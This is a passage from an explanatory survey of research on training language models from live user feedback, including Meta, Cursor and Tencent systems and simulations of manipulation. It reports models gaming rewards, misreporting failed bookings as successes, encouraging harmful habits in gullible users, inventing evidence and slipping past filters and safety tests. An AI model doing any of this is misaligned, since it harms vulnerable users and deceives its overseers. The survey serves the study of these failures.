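Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one. The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed.

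The farewells are a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured signal in a way the designers did not want. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. P[Love] reflected this correlation, and training on it produced a model that said goodbye too early. When one user typed gibberish, the high-weight version said goodbye, and again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

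P[Love] scores one reply at a time, so training doesn't penalize the model for ending a conversation, even if later replies would have earned more hearts. Meta's team suggests rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. Fresh data might also help. The experiment ran the loop once, using earlier users' hearts to train a new model and then collecting hearts from that model's users. If Meta retrained P[Love] on those newer hearts, it would probably learn that people rarely reward a goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

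The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like a product may well both add hearts and come back, without one causing the other. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the high weight raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that training on hearts makes people return.

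### Monthly versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta used users' reactions more cautiously in another product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model over 15 months. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, about one a month.

Each round starts with a sample of real conversations, which software filters for privacy and safety. Annotators then rank alternative replies by how engaging they are, and a reward model trained on these rankings supplies the main reward. Meta also trained models to predict user actions, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up. It used two of these predictions to help choose which of its models' replies to include in the training data, but did not use them directly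 as rewards.

A new version must pass automated tests and a safety review by people who try to provoke harmful replies. Meta then compares it with the current version in a week-long A/B test. Seven of the eight released versions raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them.

Nie and colleagues give four reasons for not using the predictions as a direct reward:

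- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, so a predictor can do well by recognising romantic role-play, whatever the quality of the reply.
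- The predictor relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The annotators' rankings did not prevent reward hacking either. On users' conversations, a reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testing, it did so in only 43.7%. In the A/B test, active users engaged 2.9% less with version 12 than with its predecessor. Meta has since tried to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, because a model that wins more often than that has probably learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

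Recent conversations were more useful for training than old ones. In one A/B test, a model trained on conversations with the latest version got 10.6% deeper engagement than one trained on conversations with earlier versions. On-policy data had this advantage even though training optimized only single replies to recorded conversations.

Training a model on its own conversations can also exaggerate its habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversations. Developers therefore can't assume that users are rewarding a habit just because it is growing.

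### Learning from the code that users keep

Developers of coding models can learn from what users do with a model's output instead of how they react to it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for CodeBuddy, a Tencent tool that suggests code at the cursor. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use it every day, and each triggers about 273 suggestions.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the user has finished working between those two sections, it treats whatever code is there as the right answer. A second language model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove errors, passwords and malicious code. The suggestion model then trains to imitate the trimmed code.

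Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside Tencent, whose work had not supplied the data, accepted 37.6% of suggestions from the new model and 25.0% from the old one. Tencent also improved the filters during those months, so the gain came from both better processing and the feedback.

Flattery would not help the model here, because its training target is the user's finished code rather than the user's approval. The model can still influence its own training data, because training treats a suggestion that the user accepts and leaves in place as the right answer. Programmers who come to trust the tool and check it less would therefore feed more of its mistakes back into training. Dong and colleagues raise the related problem that a user's final code may be a temporary workaround.

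### New versions within hours

Cursor's feature Tab also suggests code, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

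0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximizes the reward makes no suggestion when its confidence is below 0.25. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model's suggestions vary randomly, and each update makes high-reward suggestions more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being trained, so after every update Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect new reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

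The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. The loop seems to have learned what users wanted without changing their preferences, though a higher acceptance rate alone can't prove that.

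Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark CursorBench, and releases it if no result is significantly worse.

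In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The tests run before release can catch a version that has become worse at coding, but are less likely to catch one that has become better at managing its users, because no real user is reacting to the agent in a benchmark.

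### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, trying has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

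In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward also favoured unnecessary ones, and Composer edited far less. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

The broken calls exploited a gap in Cursor's data collection and did not depend on the user. By asking questions, however, the agent was in effect steering the interaction to protect its score. A programmer who was about to judge an edit had to answer a question instead, which postponed the judgement and could shift part of the decision onto the programmer.

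This is a mild case because the user can see the question and can usually answer it quickly, and there is no evidence that the questions changed what anyone wanted or believed. But the same kind of incentive could matter more elsewhere. For example, a chat assistant scored on thumbs-downs might learn to steer conversations away from subjects on which people often dislike its answers, and users would have more trouble noticing that.

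Composer asked more questions because they carried no penalty, while Meta's chatbot asked fewer because users seldom gave questions hearts. In both cases, the number of questions depended on the scoring rule rather than on whether users needed them. A designer who checks only whether the score is rising would miss this problem.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live feedback but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will complain, which turns each hack into a bug report. This argument is persuasive for programming, where users usually notice broken code, but less so for companionship or advice, where a user may be happy with an answer that has served them badly.

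### Learning from every few replies

Cursor pools reactions from many users before each update. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *OpenClaw-RL*, a system that can train a personal agent's weights on one person's replies. It works with OpenClaw, one of the two agent frameworks that Mao and colleagues used in their experiments on saved claims.

The agent runs on the user's device, but the model runs on a server. When the user replies, a second model, the judge, extracts up to two signals. The *evaluative signal* is a score of +1, 0 or −1 for the agent's last action, decided by a majority of several votes. If the user has to repeat a request, for example, the score is likely to be negative. The *directive signal* is a short hint about what the agent should have done, taken from a reply such as "you should have checked the file first". Some replies, such as "thanks, looks good", contain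 no hint.

To learn from a hint, the system adds it to the original prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each word in its answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, so that next time the agent behaves as if it already had the hint. Researchers call this *self-distillation* because the model with the hint serves as the teacher for the model without it. Unlike an evaluative score, which covers the whole answer, a hint can show which words were wrong.

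Four components run separately. One hosts the agent's environment, one judges replies, one trains the model, and one answers the user. The user therefore never has to wait for training, and the system loads new weights at set points between requests. In the experiments with personal agents, the system updated the model after every 16 samples and did not separately test the new weights before using them to answer the user.

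Wang and colleagues tested the agent with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done". The users did not state their preferences in their opening messages, so the agent's first answer could reliably meet them only if it had already learned them. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first answer was right in three sessions in a row.

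| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory system Mem0, weights unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Training on the directive signal alone was slow because many replies contain no correction. When each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than giving the agent a memory. It had an advantage only when the three users shared a model, so that lessons from one user could help with the others.

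The ten-session figure measures how quickly the agent learned simple, fixed preferences, most of which a program could check by counting words or looking for formatting. The student's case also shows that satisfying the user can be harmful, since the agent learned to disguise its own work.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the judge. They put the user's whole follow-up message into the prompt and compare the model's probabilities with and without it. For each token yᵢ of the original answer, the learning signal is

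Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | conversation, follow-up) − log P(yᵢ | conversation)

Both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. A negative value means the token looks worse in hindsight, and training makes it less likely. For instance, if the follow-up reduces a token's probability from 20% to 5%, its signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for only yes or no, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user objects. The signal then penalises the unnecessary words. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for a multiplication, the probabilities barely change, and the model learns almost nothing.

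In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 recorded conversations between real people and older ChatGPT models, chosen because the users had expressed some kind of feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations it rose only to 50.7%, and the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. The conversations were not on-policy, since other models had written the answers.

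The researchers tested personalization on simulated users. With a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When they reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour too. The model can therefore adapt when a user's preferences change, provided that the user objects to the old behaviour.

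Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealized assumptions, the method implicitly maximizes the reward that the user would assign to each answer. Because users write their follow-up after reading the answer, this reward resembles the final reward in Carroll and colleagues' analysis, under which a model can gain reward by influencing Bob even with a horizon of one step. If an answer talks a user into something and the user replies with enthusiasm, training would probably reinforce the persuasive wording. The experiments with simulated users could not test this, because those users' preferences changed only when the researchers changed them.

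### What is in use and what is still research

| System | Where it has run | Time between updates | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, trained on hearts | Live test of two trained versions | No repeated cycle reported | A/B test |
| Meta's AI characters | In production | About a month | Automated tests, safety review and A/B test |
| CodeBuddy | In production | Repeated training over five months | Filters on the training data |
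| Composer | In production | About five hours | Coding tests |
| Tab | In production | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated users | 16 samples | None described |
| Self-distillation from follow-ups | Recorded conversations and simulated users | As little as one reply | None described |

The fastest systems in the table also do the least checking before an update reaches users. A five-hour cycle leaves time for automated tests, but not for a week-long comparison like Meta's. Effects that take weeks to appear in users would come too late to stop the release of the version that caused them.

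Other companies use live feedback less directly. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes personalised search suggestions for the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. Part of the language model's reward comes from a second model, which ranks suggestions by how likely people are to click on them. Users' past clicks train this ranking model, which then helps train the language model.

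According to its website, Cursor is now Grok Build and still ships improved versions of Composer several times a day. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also used a form of self-distillation. When the agent called a nonexistent tool, for example, the training software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the probabilities it produced with the reminder. This resembles OpenClaw-RL's directive signal, but the hint in this example came from the training software, not from a user's reply.

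Training large agents on every reply is still difficult. *Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026) calls current practice "pseudo-continual" because data arrive all the time, but developers train on them in batches and then redeploy the model. Malde's company, Trajectory, which sells a platform for continual learning, tried self-distillation on a model with 120 billion parameters and tasks of 50 to 100 tool calls, and training became unstable. The teacher's signal kept pushing the agent toward a different route long after it had taken another, and the model's output filled with more and more hesitation words such as "wait" and "but".

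Hints can also contain too much information. A hint that a user's login has expired may teach the model to assume this instead of checking. Trajectory rewrites such hints to tell the agent only to look at the logs. Malde reports that, with these and other fixes, a 120-billion-parameter model did better on long office tasks than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some of the research does not involve users. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model plays text-based puzzle games, extracts lessons from its attempts and trains them into its weights. The method could in principle run on deployment logs instead.

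### Annotators and users as judges

In ordinary RLHF, the people who score answers are not the people who later use the model, so changes in how users react do not affect the reward. Training on live feedback includes users' reactions in the reward, so a change in users can raise the scores of later versions of the model.

That does not mean training will reward the change. P[Love] and Tab's reward cover only a short stretch of interaction, so an answer gets no credit for making someone more appreciative next month. The change can still affect training through the data. Suppose a cheerful tone gradually attracts people who like to give hearts and drives others away. The next P[Love] would be trained on feedback from a more enthusiastic group and reward still more cheerfulness, even if no individual had changed.

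The case for live feedback is that annotators are poor substitutes for users. They follow guidelines, and their goals differ from those of people who want help or company. Their judgements also go out of date quickly. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on annotators' ratings of live chats from later months, the models predicted the preferred reply only 50–55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, probably partly because the chat models and the conversations had changed.

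Hearts also give a biased sample of user feedback. Only one message in a thousand gets one, so a small and unusually emotional share of conversations determines what P[Love] learns. Annotators can take time to check an answer, while P[Love] seemed poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for them. Removing unsafe examples from its training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

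This is why Meta combined feedback from users and annotators. In the hearts experiment, annotators still judged helpfulness and safety. The AI characters learned mainly from annotators who ranked replies to real users' conversations. Users' behaviour still mattered in the A/B tests that compared versions of the characters, so users remained part of the optimization loop even though they didn't provide the main reward.

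Live feedback also lets users influence the model without the guidelines that constrain annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use repeated interactions to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour, and that their method cannot by itself distinguish such feedback from honest corrections. If the model is shared, this behaviour could affect other users too.

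## Does training on user feedback teach models to manipulate?

In simulations, training on user feedback taught a small model to manipulate users, even when only 2% of them rewarded manipulation. Later simulations reproduced the basic effect with other models and another training method, though larger models were safer in some settings and worse in others. Training on real people's ratings had a milder effect, making a model somewhat more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend.

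### A training loop with simulated users

The reward hacks that Meta and Cursor found in their products were mostly mild, such as saying goodbye too early. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same kind of training could produce serious harm. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chat model, and used other language models to play the users.

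Their training method was a repeated form of *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which learns from single replies marked as good or bad. That suits thumbs-up data, because users seldom compare two answers to the same prompt. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users from 160 new starting points.
2. A second language model takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
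3. The 10 conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-ups, and the 10 with the lowest count as thumbs-downs. The rest play no part in training.
4. KTO adjusts the weights to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
5. The adjusted model begins the next round with new users.

The rating in step 2 is an average over the probabilities that the rating model assigns to each number:

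rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

For example, if the rating model predicts a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 2, the reply scores 5. The researchers repeated the rounds until ratings stopped rising. All four links are present, and the data are on-policy.

### What the model learned

The researchers built four settings with about 130,000 starting points between them. In the first runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour.

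| Setting | Situation | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk (one reply) | A user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Approval of the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking (two replies) | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
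| Action advice (two replies) | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Trying it, because the simulated user then enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions (one reply) | The question reveals the user's politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is considering selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and tells her how to keep the inventory looking right. Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result was not specific to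 Llama.

Some of this behaviour also carried over to situations outside the training. The model trained on action advice consistently claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, although it had never trained on bookings.

The booking result is less surprising given the assistant's instructions, which stated that users could not see errors and would not know about one unless the assistant mentioned it. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest the booking after an error, which may have made it easier for the assistant to learn during training to talk users out of the booking. However, the assistant had no instruction to claim success.

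Action advice comes closest to Bob's case, because the first reply can change the user in a way that raises their rating of the second. Another model estimated how likely the user was to try the activity, and the software used that estimate to randomly decide whether they did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to consistently make users happier.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

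In real therapy-like conversations, many people would rate honest advice above approval, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. They call users *gameable* if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The assistant read notes about each user before replying. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when the assistant approved of their habit. The notes described the other users as independent, and they preferred advice against the habit.

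When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still encouraged harmful habits in that group, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. In one comparison, a version trained with 10% gameable users responds to a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and asks whether a small dose would help him through the week. His message and history are the same in both cases, but the notes about him differ. The model tells him he needs the drug when the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggests exercise or meditation when they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction does to his family.

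A shared model can learn both behaviours because the rewards don't conflict. It scores best by approving when the cue is present and advising caution when it isn't. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers' online post about the paper, adds that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. In a product with a million rated conversations a day, 2% of them would be 20,000 examples daily.

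The model learns from pooled feedback but still treats individuals differently. It doesn't need to remember anyone, because a new user's own words can show which kind of person they are. The notes in the main experiment worked like a memory store, so the researchers tested whether the model could still treat users differently without them, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users.

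| What distinguished the groups | Result |
|---|---|
| No notes, but a fairly clear difference in the first message | The model learned to target gameable users faster than with the original notes |
| No notes, and a difference that is hard to notice | It struggled with one exchange but had no trouble with two |
| Identical starting points, so that only the later conversation could differ | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% with the others |
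| Notes in which gameable users like red things and the others like blue | It learned faster than with the original notes |

The colour test shows that the cue can be any feature that predicts feedback, even one unrelated to vulnerability. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" slowed learning in the main experiment, because the safety-trained model was more careful with people described that way.

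A model that can't tell the groups apart has to bet on how many users are gameable. Suppose that gameable users rate approval 9 and caution 3, and that the others rate approval 2 and caution 8. If q is the chance that the current user is gameable, approval scores better when

9q + 2(1 − q) > 3q + 8(1 − q)

which is true when q is above one half. If only 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise q that far. The notes separated the groups about that well by design. The tests without notes used a population that was half gameable, so they do not show that a model could find a 2% minority from conversation alone.

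Training on ratings from paid annotators gives a model less opportunity to target individuals, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most people share. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work, Carroll gives the example of users who can't see a failed tool call. Withholding information about individual users from the model would not protect them from that kind of deception.

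### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from two publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. This barely helped in most settings and did not reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and filtering failed in two ways.

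In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most harmful replies, but the model still learned to write them. Some of the replies that passed were slightly more approving and got higher ratings. Training apparently pushed the model further in that direction, past what the filter would accept. By the end of the therapy runs, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation. Companies that plan to clean their feedback data may therefore find that removing every clearly harmful example is not enough if users consistently prefer the mildly bad ones.

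In booking and action advice, the filter missed subtler behaviour. It stopped the booking assistant from claiming success, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from booking. It told one user who wanted film-festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. This advice passed the filter, even though the filter had access to the failed tool call and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deceptive. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each behaviour has gone.

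A filter can also block replies in the finished product instead of removing training data. The post reports that GPT-4o-mini, used this way, caught most harmful replies in therapy talk and political questions but not in the other two settings.

Standard safety tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Scores often did not change after training, including for the model trained with 2% gameable users, and sycophancy scores improved after action-advice training. The test questions contained no sign of a gameable user, so they never triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the behaviour in therapy conversations almost as bad, which could falsely reassure a developer. The researchers expected the tests to reveal much more if they included the relevant character traits, as a reader of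 their post suggested, but a developer would have to know which traits to add.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

The researchers also had the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. In this reasoning, the model nearly always defended the harmful answer as good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a man would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, in one case arguing that the doctors were wrong.

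Williams and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found it again in models that also reasoned during training.

In a few cases, the model wrote in its reasoning about gaining control over the user. This is weak evidence of a plan, because the researchers repeatedly asked the model for its deeper motives, using a prompt they call very extreme. Models' written reasoning also doesn't reliably reflect how they reach their answers. The practical lesson is only that developers can't count on reasoning to correct a habit that training has rewarded.

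### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment's main weakness is that Williams and colleagues wrote the users' reactions themselves. The instructions for gameable users said, in effect, that they wanted approval for overspending or drinking, so it is unsurprising that training found this reward. The more informative results are that a few rounds were enough to overcome the model's safety training, and that the model learned to distinguish gameable users from the others.

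Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation need not represent typical users, because if a small minority of real people give feedback like this, a model could learn to target them. They expected an equivalent experiment on real people to be costly and possibly unethical. They also cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in which ordinary RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. They argue that this study probably understates the risk, because evaluators should be harder to exploit than users.

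Conversations lasted only one or two replies, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow influence. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much beyond what they saw with one or two. They blame their training method and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the failed runs also fit the view that long-horizon influence is hard to learn.

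The experiments also do not show that training changed what users wanted. In the therapy-talk setting, the user already wants to drink or gamble, and the model learns to recognise and indulge that wish. A high rating for one reply doesn't mean the person's tastes or values have changed. Williams and colleagues make the same distinction, calling this behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserving "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person. By this standard, three of the four settings show feedback gaming. Only the action-advice setting rewards the model for changing the user's course of action, and that experiment ends after the next reply.

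This limits the result as evidence of preference shaping, but not as evidence of harm. Someone who relapses because a chatbot approved has been harmed even if their preferences haven't changed.

### Later simulations

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four settings using 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers to gameable users became than its answers to the others. Models again learned to treat the two groups differently, but model size had opposite effects in different settings.

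| Setting | Correlation between model size and harm aimed at gameable users |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

These rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, show that larger models were safer in therapy talk and more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the action-advice setting more like therapy talk. When they told the model that it was a therapist, larger models no longer tended to do worse. Larger models became clearly safer only when the researchers also described vulnerable users openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they also seem better at detecting and exploiting a tone that suggests the user wants approval.

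The protection in therapy talk came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. However, developers could not have spotted the risk in advance. Three Qwen chat models showed no difference between the groups at the start, yet one of them ended up worse than two smaller models. Of seven standard safety tests, only a sycophancy test strongly predicted harm, and it did so only in action advice.

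The training method may explain why many models took longer than Llama to learn harmful behavior. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compared five replies to the same prompt and mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write. The original KTO procedure picked the best 10 conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it scored well. This suggests that the choice of algorithm affects the risk, but the comparison is indirect because the two studies also used different models and mixes of users. The 11 models were also no newer than the original one, and using a half-and-half mix of users did not retest the 2% result.

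Newer models and slightly longer conversations appear in Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. There the reward was the change in a simulated listener's belief, which is closer to Chollet's operator than to a thumbs-up button. Models from the Qwen3 family played a prosecutor and had three messages to persuade a simulated juror, using evidence from historical London trials. The reward was essentially

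μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief that the defendant should be convicted, and μ₃ is the belief after the third message. With a sceptical juror who began at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they later played a house seller or a nutritionist.

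Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, and the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. Some of the invented claims seem to have been errors rather than deception, since the models became worse during training at recognising their own false claims. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable persuasion, some training on honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Teaching the models to detect invented claims did not reliably help.

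### Do real people reward harmful answers?

Real conversations support one assumption behind the simulations, that some people approve of answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for answers that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or script personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than average. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, which is rarer than 2% but still a large number at Claude's scale.

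Training for engagement may also encourage manipulation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the model, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. The link may not be causal, since people who want romance may also want long conversations. Even so, training that rewarded length would favour such messages.

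*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on ratings from 1,500 real people who had tried various chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was the original Llama 3.1 8B. The second had been trained on everyone's ratings, and the third had also learned a set of numbers for each person. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt.

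People preferred both trained models to the original, rating the pooled version 4.3 points higher and the personal version 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale. Training on the ratings raised sycophancy by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale, efforts to build a relationship by 0.63, and specific, tailored content by 0.46. All three traits raised people's ratings. Kirk and colleagues' estimates of each trait's effect suggest that the extra specificity added about 2.2 points and the extra sycophancy about 1.1, so sycophancy accounts for less than half of the trained models' appeal.

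This experiment ran the loop only once, on ratings of other models' answers, and did not test for harm aimed at particular people. It shows the first step towards the behaviour in the simulations, but not that further rounds would produce that behaviour.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, which gives some indication of how reliable simulated users are. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real people, but they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time. Guessing would have matched 25% of the time, and people agreed with their own ratings 69% of the time. Simulations may therefore be a fair guide to what training on feedback does on average, but they are a weaker guide to targeting, which depends on how individuals differ. Real gameable users may also be much harder to recognise than the simulated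 ones Williams and colleagues wrote.

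## Can the loop close through the developer instead of the model?

The loop can close through a developer who ships the winner of an A/B test. That developer is running an *outer loop*, a slower process that selects among versions by their results. This process can favour versions that influence users, even if training never rewards that influence. The clearest evidence comes from simulations. OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is a real case of an outer loop selecting a bad version, but there is no evidence that this version was rewarded for changing what users wanted.

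### Incentives that training hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) start with a recommender that developers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score rises if it makes better predictions, but also if its recommendations change the audience so that clicks become easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes. The paper calls this effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, because the system alters the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift is sometimes welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

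An incentive can exist without affecting what a learner does, so Krueger and colleagues distinguish several cases.

| Incentive | Meaning | Example: driving away unpredictable readers |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The behaviour would not raise the score | All readers are equally easy to predict |
| Hidden | The behaviour would raise the score, but the learner would not pick it up more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Training credits each prediction only with its own accuracy |
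| Revealed | With enough capacity and training, the learner would pick it up more often than chance | Some process compares recommenders after their audiences have changed |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The recommender drives those readers away |

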